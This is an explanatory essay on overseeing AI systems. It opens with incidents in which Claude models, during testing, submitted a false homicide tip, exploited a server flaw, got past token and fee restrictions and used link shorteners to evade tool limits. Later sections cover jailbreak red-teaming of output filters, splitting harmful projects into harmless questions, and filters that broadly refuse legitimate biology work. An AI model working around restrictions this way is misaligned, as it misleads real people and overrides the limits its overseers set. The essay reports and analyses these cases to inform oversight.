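On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invented and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages, on a Philadelphia police website, described an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site contained no description of the killer.

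The instructions barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. But the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It reported the tip to the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Anthropic took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

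Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was anything to report, so a stricter reporting deadline would have helped very little. Notification came nine days after discovery, which would have met California's 15-day deadline if the law had covered an incident this minor.

The tip did little harm because the website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to police records cited in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's oversight played no part in that. If the tip had reached a detective, 81 days would have been long enough to waste a good deal of work or to cast suspicion on an innocent person. Nobody could stop the submission, because no person had to approve it. The reviewer's other three conditions never applied.

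The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link shorteners to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". It attributes most of them to what it calls persistence, in which Claude cannot finish a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

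### What an incident report can change

An incident report prevents harm only if it leads to a change before the next incident. Somebody has to notice the problem, find its cause and tell a person who can fix it, and that person has to act in time.

Finding the cause of an incident takes good records. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the example of a bank that reviews any payment with a fraud score of 0.75 or more. A payment scores 0.72, goes through and turns out to be fraudulent. The model may have scored it badly, or the threshold may be too high for that type of payment, and these faults need different repairs. To tell them apart, investigators need to know the score, the threshold, the version of the model and the data it had at the time.

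Solozobov judges that rule-based software can supply five of the six kinds of record an investigation needs, and that systems of AI agents cannot fully supply any, because they spread a decision over many steps and sometimes over several companies. The assessment is conceptual and seems too pessimistic for simple cases. Anthropic kept enough records of the July test to report the exact words of the tip and the gap in the instructions. But Anthropic ran both the model and the test, whereas an agent assembled from several companies' products would leave its records in several places.

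The lesson also has to reach the right company. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while customers know the use but may never hear about the weaknesses. Commercial secrecy keeps them from sharing this information. They conclude that retrospective supervision becomes ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous AI. That is fair if a supervisor reviews only one firm's past conduct, but other firms can learn from public reports. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, attributes the break-ins to misconfigured test environments. Any developer who reads it can check for the same mistake.

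Some lessons have led to changes within weeks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a security test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as was its standard practice. It no longer does this as standard, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

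Later that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a new automated check for models trying to break out of a test or unexpectedly getting online. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This preventive control resulted from an investigation after the fact. But the check might not have stopped the Philadelphia tip, since that model was supposed to be online and was only filling in a form. After finding the tip, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would catch such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models.

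Other lessons come too late to help the people or products involved. One of the four break-ins, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search missed it, and staff found it only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. By then, the finished model had been on sale for months.

In another of the security incidents, a harmful software package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). An investigation weeks later could not undo that, but it could still work out who was at fault, and Anthropic traced the internet connection to a misunderstanding with a testing partner. Prevention requires an accurate account of what happened within the hour, while an account used to assign blame is just as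 useful in court a year later.

### Setting limits before an agent acts

If people cannot review an agent's actions one by one, they might decide in advance what it may do. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) call this anticipatory oversight in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Their example is the head of a research group whose AI secretary answers her email, arranges meetings and declines requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If it handled 40 items an hour and she spent a minute checking each, the checking would take two-thirds of her working day.

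She instead writes an agenda for the agent. It sets out the purposes of the work, what the agent may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules do not settle a case, and when it must stop and ask her. Training makes the agent responsive to the agenda, and technical barriers, such as limits on which tools it can use, hold even if the training fails. Afterwards she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

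Suppose the agent declines meetings for a week, each time for a sensible reason, but most of the people it turns away are her students. No single refusal looks wrong, so approving them one by one might not have revealed the problem. When she sees the pattern, she adds a rule that gives students priority, but it can't restore the meetings they missed that week.

The proposal meets the first condition, that the reviewer sees the output in time, only for actions the agent refers to her. If it refers 5% of 40 items an hour, she has two to look at, which is manageable. She sees the other 38 afterwards or never, and the agent or a program has to recognise which two matter.

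A person's ability to judge improves in one way, because she can think harder about one page of rules than about 300 emails a day. But she has to foresee what the rules should cover. The Philadelphia test had something like an agenda, with a list of forbidden actions, and the list had a gap. Baum and colleagues would call this a specification failure. They warn against relying on closed lists of rules and want an agenda to include the reasons behind the rules. An instruction not to mislead real people would have covered the police form, and the ban on submitting anything destructive arguably did cover it. But such instructions work only if the model applies them correctly, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not recognise a false tip in a murder case as destructive.

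According to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, Anthropic believes clearer limits might have prevented some of the October failures. Anthropic adds that it also relies on training and automated checks because people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

She has full authority before the agent starts, since she can refuse to use it. Once it is running, her authority depends on the mechanisms that enforce the agenda. Software that blocked every form submission would have stopped the false tip regardless of the model's reasoning, but it would also have stopped many harmless tasks. A written instruction is much weaker against a model that works around restrictions. Baum and colleagues accept this, and argue that if nobody can build mechanisms that make an agent follow its agenda, people should not deploy it for high-risk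 work. Their proposal is therefore partly a rule about release.

They also worry that the paperwork could create an illusion of control, with unenforced agendas and inspections that nobody takes seriously. Their paper is philosophical and reports no test of whether people given this role prevent more harm than ordinary reviewers do.

The head of the group would have a reason to use her authority, because Baum and colleagues would make her answerable for any harm her role obliges her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. She would have to explain herself to the student or colleague affected. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a separate question, so this duty alone would expose her only to an awkward conversation. But each question from the agent takes a minute of her time, which gives her a daily reason to let it ask less often.

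## Deciding whether to release a single output

The critics' fourth premise is that a check before release could stop enough hazardous outputs without unacceptable drawbacks. Human reviewers can read only a small fraction of what a popular chatbot writes, so software has to make most release decisions. People still have to decide what the software looks for and how readily it blocks outputs, and somebody has to deal with the outputs it blocks.

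### What a release mechanism needs

A release mechanism for outputs needs seven things. The table applies them to the earlier example of a user who asks a chatbot for a program that breaks into a hospital's booking system.

| Requirement | In the hospital example |
|---|---|
| A written hazard standard | Working break-in programs count as hazardous, and general advice on passwords does not |
| A checkpoint that every output passes | No user receives a program until a filter has scored it |
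| A default for uncertain cases | If the filter cannot tell an attack from a security test, the service holds the program |
| Someone with authority to hold or release | A named safety manager whom the sales team cannot overrule |
| Access levels for verified users | The hospital's own security testers can get the program after proving who they are |
| A time limit, with an appeal | A tester who gets a refusal hears from a person within two days |
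| A record | The company can find out later which rule and which score led to the decision |

Anthropic published a hazard standard for cybersecurity after Claude Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026. The standard sorts requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders, and Anthropic wants its filters to block all of them. High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, are part of many security professionals' daily work, but Fable 5 blocks them too until Anthropic has better ways to give access only to people it trusts. The filters allow many low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but still block a large fraction. Benign uses, such as debugging, should go through.

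The standard compares an output with what attackers can already get elsewhere. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find it before any other tool would have helped attackers greatly. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output gives them nothing new. A company therefore has to keep revising its standard. The comparison is also risky, because if every developer measures its model against the others, one company with weak safeguards could lower the standard for all of them.

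An explicit release decision is easy to leave out by accident. Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) point out in *SAFESHIELD* that a system without one effectively releases every response it generates. Their system, built for small language models, decides separately whether to accept a request, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence to answer it and whether to deliver the answer. In one experiment, they withheld the evidence gathered in earlier stages from the final check. The accuracy of its release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, although the safeguards had not changed.

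Their system also records each decision, including decisions to release an output, with the rule and evidence behind it. A company that recorded only blocked outputs could not look for its false negatives.

Authority matters most when somebody sets the filter's threshold, the score above which it blocks an output, because that one setting determines what happens in millions of cases. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), a proposed design for controlling high-impact AI systems, would also limit what the software may do on its own. The software could hold a response, but reporting the user to anyone outside the company would require corroborating evidence and an authorised person's approval, since a dangerous-looking text is weak evidence of the user's intent.

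### The decision rule

Suppose an output brings a benefit B if it is harmless and causes a loss L if it is hazardous, and let p be the probability that it is hazardous. Releasing it is worth, on average,

(1 − p)B − pL

while holding it is worth nothing. Releasing is better only if (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which means

p < B / (B + L)

If L is nine times B, the company should release any output with less than a 10% chance of being hazardous. That limit might suit a restaurant recommendation. If L is a million times B, which is closer to the stakes of helping with a weapon, the limit is about one in a million. The same company therefore needs different limits for different subjects.

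B should include any harm that the answer would prevent. If a hospital engineer needs help closing a security hole, refusing leaves patients exposed. If counting that harm raises B to 1,000 and L stays at a million, the limit rises to about one in a thousand.

The limit also depends on what the user gets instead, and a good substitute justifies more caution. When Fable 5's filters block a request, the service sends it to a less capable model. If the weaker answer is harmless and worth 0.8 to an honest user, the user loses only 0.2 when the better one is withheld, and the limit falls to about one in five million.

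Eslamimehr's design uses a stricter rule. The system first discards every response whose catastrophic risk exceeds a fixed ceiling, however useful it is, and then picks the most useful of the rest. If every response exceeds the ceiling, it picks the least risky option. This protects against a company that convinces itself that B is very large, but the rule would refuse the hospital engineer's request at a level of risk that the first rule would accept.

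Both rules need an estimate of p, and the estimate may be wrong. Eslamimehr handles this by assuming the worst in some share ε of cases. If the worst case is that the output is certainly hazardous, the probability to use is

(1 − ε)p + ε

Suppose a filter estimates the hazard at one in ten million, but there is a one in 10,000 chance that the estimate is worthless. The formula then gives about one in 10,000, which is 100 times the limit for L = 1,000,000. A company that reasoned this way about every output would release almost nothing. So it has to reserve the highest values of L for a few subjects, such as virology, and accept that its filter may fail to recognise outputs on those subjects.

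### The same filter in ordinary and hostile traffic

A hypothetical filter catches 95% of hazardous outputs and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. The table shows its results on a million outputs when 10 are hazardous and when 1,000 are.

| | Ordinary traffic | Hostile traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous outputs | 10 | 1,000 |
| Hazardous outputs caught | 9.5 | 950 |
| Harmless outputs wrongly flagged | about 5,000 | about 4,995 |
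| All outputs flagged | about 5,010 | about 5,945 |
| Hazardous outputs that pass | 0.5 | 50 |
| Risk in an output that passes | about 5 in 10 million | about 5 in 100,000 |

In ordinary traffic, the filter lowers the risk from 10 in a million to 0.5 in a million, which is below the limit of one in a million. Only about one flagged output in 527 is hazardous, so nearly everyone whose answer the service holds back has done nothing wrong. Under the decision rule, the service should still hold every flagged output, because a risk of one in 527 is about 1,900 times the limit.

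In hostile traffic, hazardous outputs pass the filter at about 50 times the allowed rate. The filter is as accurate as before, but more of the outputs are hazardous, so it misses more. It stops being good enough once about 20 outputs in a million are hazardous. At 1,000 in a million, it would have to catch about 99.9% of them. The same filter can therefore suffice for ordinary users and fail badly for hostile ones, and a company can't tell from accuracy alone which situation it is in.

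Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, someone who makes 14 attempts has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A service that blocks the output but ignores repeated attempts loses much of the filter's protection.

Adding more filters looks like the obvious remedy. Three independent filters that each miss 5% would together miss only about one hazard in 8,000, which is enough even for the hostile traffic in the table, at the price of wrongly flagging about 1.5% of harmless outputs. But filters that share training data or an underlying model tend to fail together. Eslamimehr shows that if there is a probability γ of a failure that disables all of them at once, the chance of missing a hazard can be as high as

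γ + (1 − γ) × (the product of the filters' separate miss rates)

With γ = 1%, the three filters could miss about 1% of hazards however good each one is, and the traffic that passes would be about ten times over the limit. A fourth filter of the same kind would barely help, so a company would do better to add a safeguard that works differently.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented output filters are Anthropic's. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what a model may and may not help with. The rules allow a model to explain school chemistry, for example, but not to help someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote example requests and answers of both kinds, which software translated and reworded for variety. The researchers used these examples to train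 one filter that scores the user's request and another that scores the answer.

The second filter works while the model is still writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the service stops the answer if that estimate is too high. A chatbot that displays its text immediately can therefore have a checkpoint, although the user will already have seen the beginning of a blocked answer.

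About 183 active testers tried to break an early version of the filter. They could earn up to $15,000 for finding a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets harmful answers to nearly any question in a subject. In more than 3,000 hours of testing, nobody got all ten forbidden questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a commercial product. The test also exposed a fault outside the filter. The service sent some participants up to 128 more tokens after the filter flagged an answer, so a company needs to test the whole system for checking and stopping answers, not just the filter.

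The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons and tested it with automated attacks. The table compares it with its successor, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Some of the figures come from Anthropic's own summary of both systems.

| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| What the filters examine | The request and the answer separately | The model's internal activity, then the request and answer together |
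| Results under attack | Success rate of automated attacks fell from 86% to 4.4% | Human testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals in ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filters | 0.05% of requests |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |

The 2026 system uses less compute because it has two stages. The first is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the model has already produced while writing, so it adds almost no compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a second filter that needs more compute, and whether the service blocks the answer depends on the two scores combined. The probe can be oversensitive because the exchanges it flags are checked again rather than refused outright.

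Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% probably came from changes other than the new design, such as where Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold. When they ran their own version of the older system on real traffic, it flagged only 0.073%. The 0.05% figure comes from a month in which the system scored real requests without blocking them.

The evidence of greater robustness is also thin. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, they would have expected to find between three and four in 198,000 attempts on the new system. If the new system were no more robust, the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but they are not, because one tester may make thousands of similar ones.

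Covering more kinds of weapons also raises the refusal rate. The improved 2025 filters refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic when their rules covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, between four and five times as much as with the chemical rules alone.

Testers later found ways past the 2025 system and an intermediate version of its successor, and Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant. The 2026 system checks every exchange with about 1% more computing, which is strong evidence that checking every output need not take too much computing, though doubts remain about the attacks such filters miss.

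### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal risk control is a statistical method for setting a filter's threshold so that its expected error rate stays under a chosen limit. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) lists the rate of safety violations among the errors it can control.

The company starts with a calibration set, a collection of examples whose correct labels it knows. Suppose experts have identified 2,000 hazardous outputs, and the company wants to miss no more than 1% of such outputs in future. It chooses the most permissive threshold for which

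(misses + 1) / (examples + 1) ≤ 1%

This allows 19 misses, because 20 divided by 2,001 is just under 1%. The 1 added to both numbers accounts for the next output. If that output comes from the same source as the calibration examples, the chance of missing it is at most 1%. The guarantee does not depend on how the filter works or whether its scores are accurate, but a poor filter will need a threshold so strict that it blocks a lot of harmless material.

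A company needs a lot of data to guarantee a low rate of missed hazards. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 0.1%, roughly what the hostile traffic in the earlier example required, it needs at least 999 hazardous examples and a threshold that catches every one. To guarantee directly that at most one output in a million is a missed hazard, it would need about a million labelled outputs with no misses.

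The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because it holds on average over all the calibration sets a company might have collected. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, calculate that with 500 examples and a limit of 10%, there is a 48% chance of drawing a set that leads to a true error rate above 10%. Stricter versions make such a result unlikely by demanding a larger safety margin. One that *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (2026) applies to language models adds

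√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

to the observed error rate, where n is the number of calibration examples above the threshold and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. With δ = 10%, certifying an error rate of 1% takes about 15,000 examples, even if the model got all of them right.

All these versions assume that new cases and calibration cases are drawn at random from the same pool. Hostile users break this assumption by changing a request until the filter passes the answer, so the hazardous outputs they obtain are ones the filter scores wrongly. A filter could therefore meet its 1% limit on the calibration cases and still miss most of the hazardous outputs that a determined attacker obtains.

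Hultberg and colleagues can correct for a change in traffic if the company knows how much more or less common each kind of case has become. Nobody knows that for an attack that doesn't exist yet. Eslamimehr's design suspends the guarantee when traffic shifts, which avoids a false guarantee but leaves the company without one during an attack. The method looks more useful for limiting wrongful refusals, because honest users have no reason to search for requests that the filter will misjudge.

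### Blocking when unsure

Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says the margin for Fable 5's cybersecurity filters was much larger than in any earlier launch. A minor jailbreak may therefore unlock only the harmless requests inside the margin. After Anthropic repaired the filters in June 2026, they blocked over 99% of attempts to use the technique that had worried the US government, but they also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

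Anthropic went further in biology. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a weaker model. It expected many false positives but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for more precise filters would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Launching with the broad block let people use the model for coding and writing sooner, but biologists had to rely on the weaker model for almost all their biology questions.

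An update in August cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%. Patients asking about lab results and students learning biology should notice the difference. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, which left Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish miss rates for the old and new filters in the announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether the update made the filter less safe.

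Cautious defaults are hardest on people whose legitimate work looks like an attack. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cyber defenders were getting high refusal rates from frontier models across the industry. A more accurate filter can only partly help them, because a security tester and a criminal may want the same program.

### Access for verified users

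Requests like these are dual-use, meaning the same answer can serve a good or a bad purpose. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. The text does not reveal whether a vaccine researcher or an aspiring terrorist wrote it, and either could claim to work in a laboratory.

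Wybitul's proposal, which is untested, is that a service refuse such requests by default and open each category of knowledge to people who prove who they are. In biology, basic knowledge would be open to everyone, some laboratory protocols would require an identity check, and the most sensitive questions would require a biosafety certificate. An identity check costs less than $2 per user. Wybitul estimates that even requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

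The decision rule explains why verification helps. Suppose a program for testing a network's defences has B = 1 and L = 10,000, so the service can release it only if fewer than about one in 10,000 of the people requesting it are attackers. If one in 1,000 is an attacker, the service should refuse them all. An identity check might turn away 95% of attackers and 20% of honest users, because they lack the right papers or give up. About one in 16,000 of those who pass would then be an attacker, so the service could release the program to them. If L were a million, the same check would leave the share of attackers more than 60 times over the limit, so identity checks suit dangerous professional tools better than outputs that could enable a catastrophe.

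Both Anthropic and OpenAI now run such schemes for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, in its form of October 2026, has three tiers.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 people | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
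| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 people | None |

Individuals must show a government-issued identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A company's in-house attack testers must also show that the company has a serious security programme and that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier together with the US government. Every tier forbids some uses, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

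OpenAI's Daybreak scheme has two tiers, Blue and Red, and OpenAI requires more proof for more capable models. A verified individual in the Blue tier gets fewer refusals from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI loosens the safeguards on the stronger GPT-6.2 Astra only for organisations with Red approval, and individuals cannot apply for it. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* likewise offers its biology tier to vetted organisations.

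A verified user can still misuse an answer, pass it on or lose control of the account. To make accounts harder to steal, OpenAI has required individual members of its cyber programme to log in with a hardware-backed passkey since September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that identity and use-case checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and it keeps its other safeguards in place.

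Verification also links people's names to their most sensitive questions, so a leak or government snooping could harm them. Wybitul acknowledges this risk and that some countries do not issue the certificates a service might require. A capable researcher in such a country would get the same refusal as an attacker unless the company offered another way to get verified, such as a manual review.

### Time limits and appeals

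If an output is held for review without a deadline, the delay can become a refusal that nobody decided on. When criminals are inside a hospital's network, its engineers cannot wait even two days for permission to use a tool. Unless the company keeps staff on call, only advance approval of people is fast enough for urgent requests, so the engineers need to have applied before the attack.

The written standard should also state what happens when the deadline passes. If the service then released the output automatically, an attacker would only have to wait for the reviewers to fall behind, but automatic refusal would turn away honest users whenever a staff shortage delayed review. The decision rule favours refusal where L is very large and release where it is small, so the default should differ by category.

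Existing appeals are modest. An applicant whom Anthropic rejects can apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence, and OpenAI tells approved users to contact its support staff if a filter blocks a clearly defensive request. In both cases, the company that refused also hears the complaint. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees policy violations. An outside reviewer would be fairer to users but would need to understand the filter and see the hazardous material, which adds another person who could leak it.

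### Harm assembled from harmless answers

A filter that checks one exchange at a time can classify every exchange correctly and still help to cause a disaster. An attacker can split a dangerous project into ordinary questions, each of which the filter correctly allows, and then combine the answers. Making the filter more accurate does not solve this problem, because no single output is hazardous by the written standard.

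An attack is normally harder when it requires information about many steps. Sharma and colleagues give a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step of a complicated process. If the process has ten steps and the chances are independent, the attacker gets all ten answers only about 0.6% of the time. But this assumes that the questions look dangerous enough for the filter to block some of them. If the attacker can replace each one with an innocent question that the filter passes 99% of the time, the attacker gets all ten answers about 90% of the time.

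A company can look for the pattern across a user's whole history. The earlier example of an AI agent that reads a database and then emails an outsider has the same structure, and a check on the sequence can catch it because both steps pass through one system. To do the same for chatbot users, a company has to store their conversations, which Anthropic requires most members of its cyber programme to accept. Attackers can respond by spreading their questions over several accounts or several companies' models. They can also put some questions to a model running on their own computer, where no company sees them.

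Wybitul proposes requiring credentials for the ordinary-looking pieces of a dangerous project too, starting with those that are rarely needed for anything harmless. An attacker would then need real credentials, not just clever wording. This burdens honest users more than the rest of the proposal does, because they would need credentials for answers they can now get freely. It also works only if some piece of the dangerous project is uncommon in legitimate work. Wybitul accepts that some harmful knowledge may break down entirely into parts that are essential to ordinary science, and restricting those would deny students answers they need for their coursework.

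## Holding back dangerous findings

Some outputs are dangerous because they are both true and new. Suppose an AI system discovers a flaw in booking software that 300 hospitals use. The hospitals need to know about it to protect themselves, but a criminal who learned of it could break into any of them. Blocking the output would leave the flaw in place, and the next person to find it might be a criminal. Whoever holds the finding has to decide who should get it first and how long everyone else should wait.

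### Information that nobody can take back

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The danger may come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. It may also come from a general idea, because a capable team that learns something is possible may be able to work out the details alone. Even drawing attention to published facts can add to the risk, since it saves an attacker from searching through many less effective options.

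Withholding a finding is usually an easier mistake to correct than publishing it, because a withheld finding can be published later, while a published one cannot be taken back. Once attackers discover the same thing themselves, withholding stops being useful and starts to do harm, because the people who could defend against the danger do not know about it.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it. A foreign intelligence service might discover the hospital flaw without help, and a teenage vandal might not understand the report, so withholding it mainly stops people whose skill falls between theirs. Shevlane and Dafoe also reject researchers' frequent defence that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because every laboratory could use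 it. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want their whole field to make.

Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom points out that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### Telling the software maker first

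Computer security has a well-established process for handling dangerous findings, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to write a fix, or patch, and then publishes. The researcher decides when to publish, based mainly on whether the maker has had a fair chance to fix the flaw. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days and, if the patch is ready by then, waits another 30 for users to install it. Without a deadline, a maker could leave the flaw unfixed for years while its customers assumed they were safe.

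Shevlane and Dafoe explain why this works for software. Makers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it to users. Other people are also fairly likely to find the same flaw, so trying to keep it secret forever would probably fail.

The process can still go wrong. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported the Log4Shell flaw to the software's maintainers on 24 November 2021. Details were public by 9 December, and attackers were soon looking for unpatched systems. Many organisations did not know which of their products contained the faulty component. In the hospital case, the maker might write a patch in two weeks, but a hospital that cannot easily take its booking system offline might need months to install it. Meanwhile, attackers can work out what the patch repaired by comparing the old and new versions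 of the software.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, teams led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka and Ron Fouchier submitted papers about H5N1 bird flu to the journals *Nature* and *Science*. Both teams had produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu might spread between people. H5N1 rarely infected people, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. The findings were a warning to health officials that the virus could become able to spread among mammals, which had been uncertain. The papers also contained details that might help somebody make such a virus deliberately.

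The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, what to do. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended publishing the general conclusions without the methods and other details needed to repeat the experiments. The government passed this nonbinding advice on to the authors and journals. Both journals agreed in principle, on condition that the government develop a mechanism to go with the redaction, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. The government was already working on secure access for people with a legitimate need for the details.

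No such mechanism was ready by February, when the World Health Organization brought together 22 participants, including people directly involved in the research. Its report, reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), concluded that redaction was not workable for these papers. Nobody had a practical way to share the details confidentially with scientists in many countries. Some participants noted that knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing, because the methods were not new. Redaction might therefore have kept useful details from flu-monitoring laboratories without stopping the most capable attackers.

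The board met again in March to consider revised versions. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board favoured unrestricted publication unless somebody could directly misuse the information to cause a significant risk in the near term, or the risk was so great that no benefit could justify it. It unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 for publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific clarifications.

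The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's mutations did, and that his paper could help somebody misuse the research soon. The majority had also seen new evidence that knowing the mutations could help officials monitor wild viruses and choose vaccines. The dissenters replied that existing monitoring was too weak to catch a dangerous strain before it spread.

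The US health secretary accepted the new advice on 20 April, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. Kawaoka's paper came out on 2 May and Fouchier's on 22 June, 134 and 185 days after the government announced the original advice. It is hard to say what the delay achieved. It gave experts time to clarify the results and discuss laboratory safety, but it produced no way to share sensitive details with only the right people.

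The board itself thought the review had come too late, and said researchers should identify such problems early in a project rather than when a paper is ready. A US policy issued that month required regular reviews of government-funded research on certain dangerous pathogens. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the American approach to such research as the most technically mature attempt to set thresholds for capabilities that could enable mass harm. Even so, a third of the voting experts disagreed with the rest about whether Fouchier's paper crossed the threshold.

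### Controlling what people can do with the information

Screening DNA orders can stop someone from obtaining dangerous DNA even if its sequence is already public. Laboratories can order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and a person who knows a dangerous sequence may still need a supplier to make it. Suppliers that screen compare each order with a list of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and check who the customer is.

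Screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States began as a voluntary industry practice. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the rules. Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA, report flagged orders, and keep records for at least eight years. The US standards agency NIST maintains the list and tests the screening systems. The policy sets no date on which a dangerous sequence becomes freely available. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

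The policy takes full effect only in October 2027, so there are no results to judge yet. It leaves privately funded laboratories free to buy from suppliers that do not screen, and NIST may not get enough money to do its part. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises reporting by *Science* in which the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall notes that the rules cover new DNA-printing machines but not the many already in laboratories, and that people can modify DNA without ordering it. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, worries that an attacker could divide a project among several suppliers, much as a chatbot user might divide it into harmless questions.

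The policy applies only in the United States, but Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

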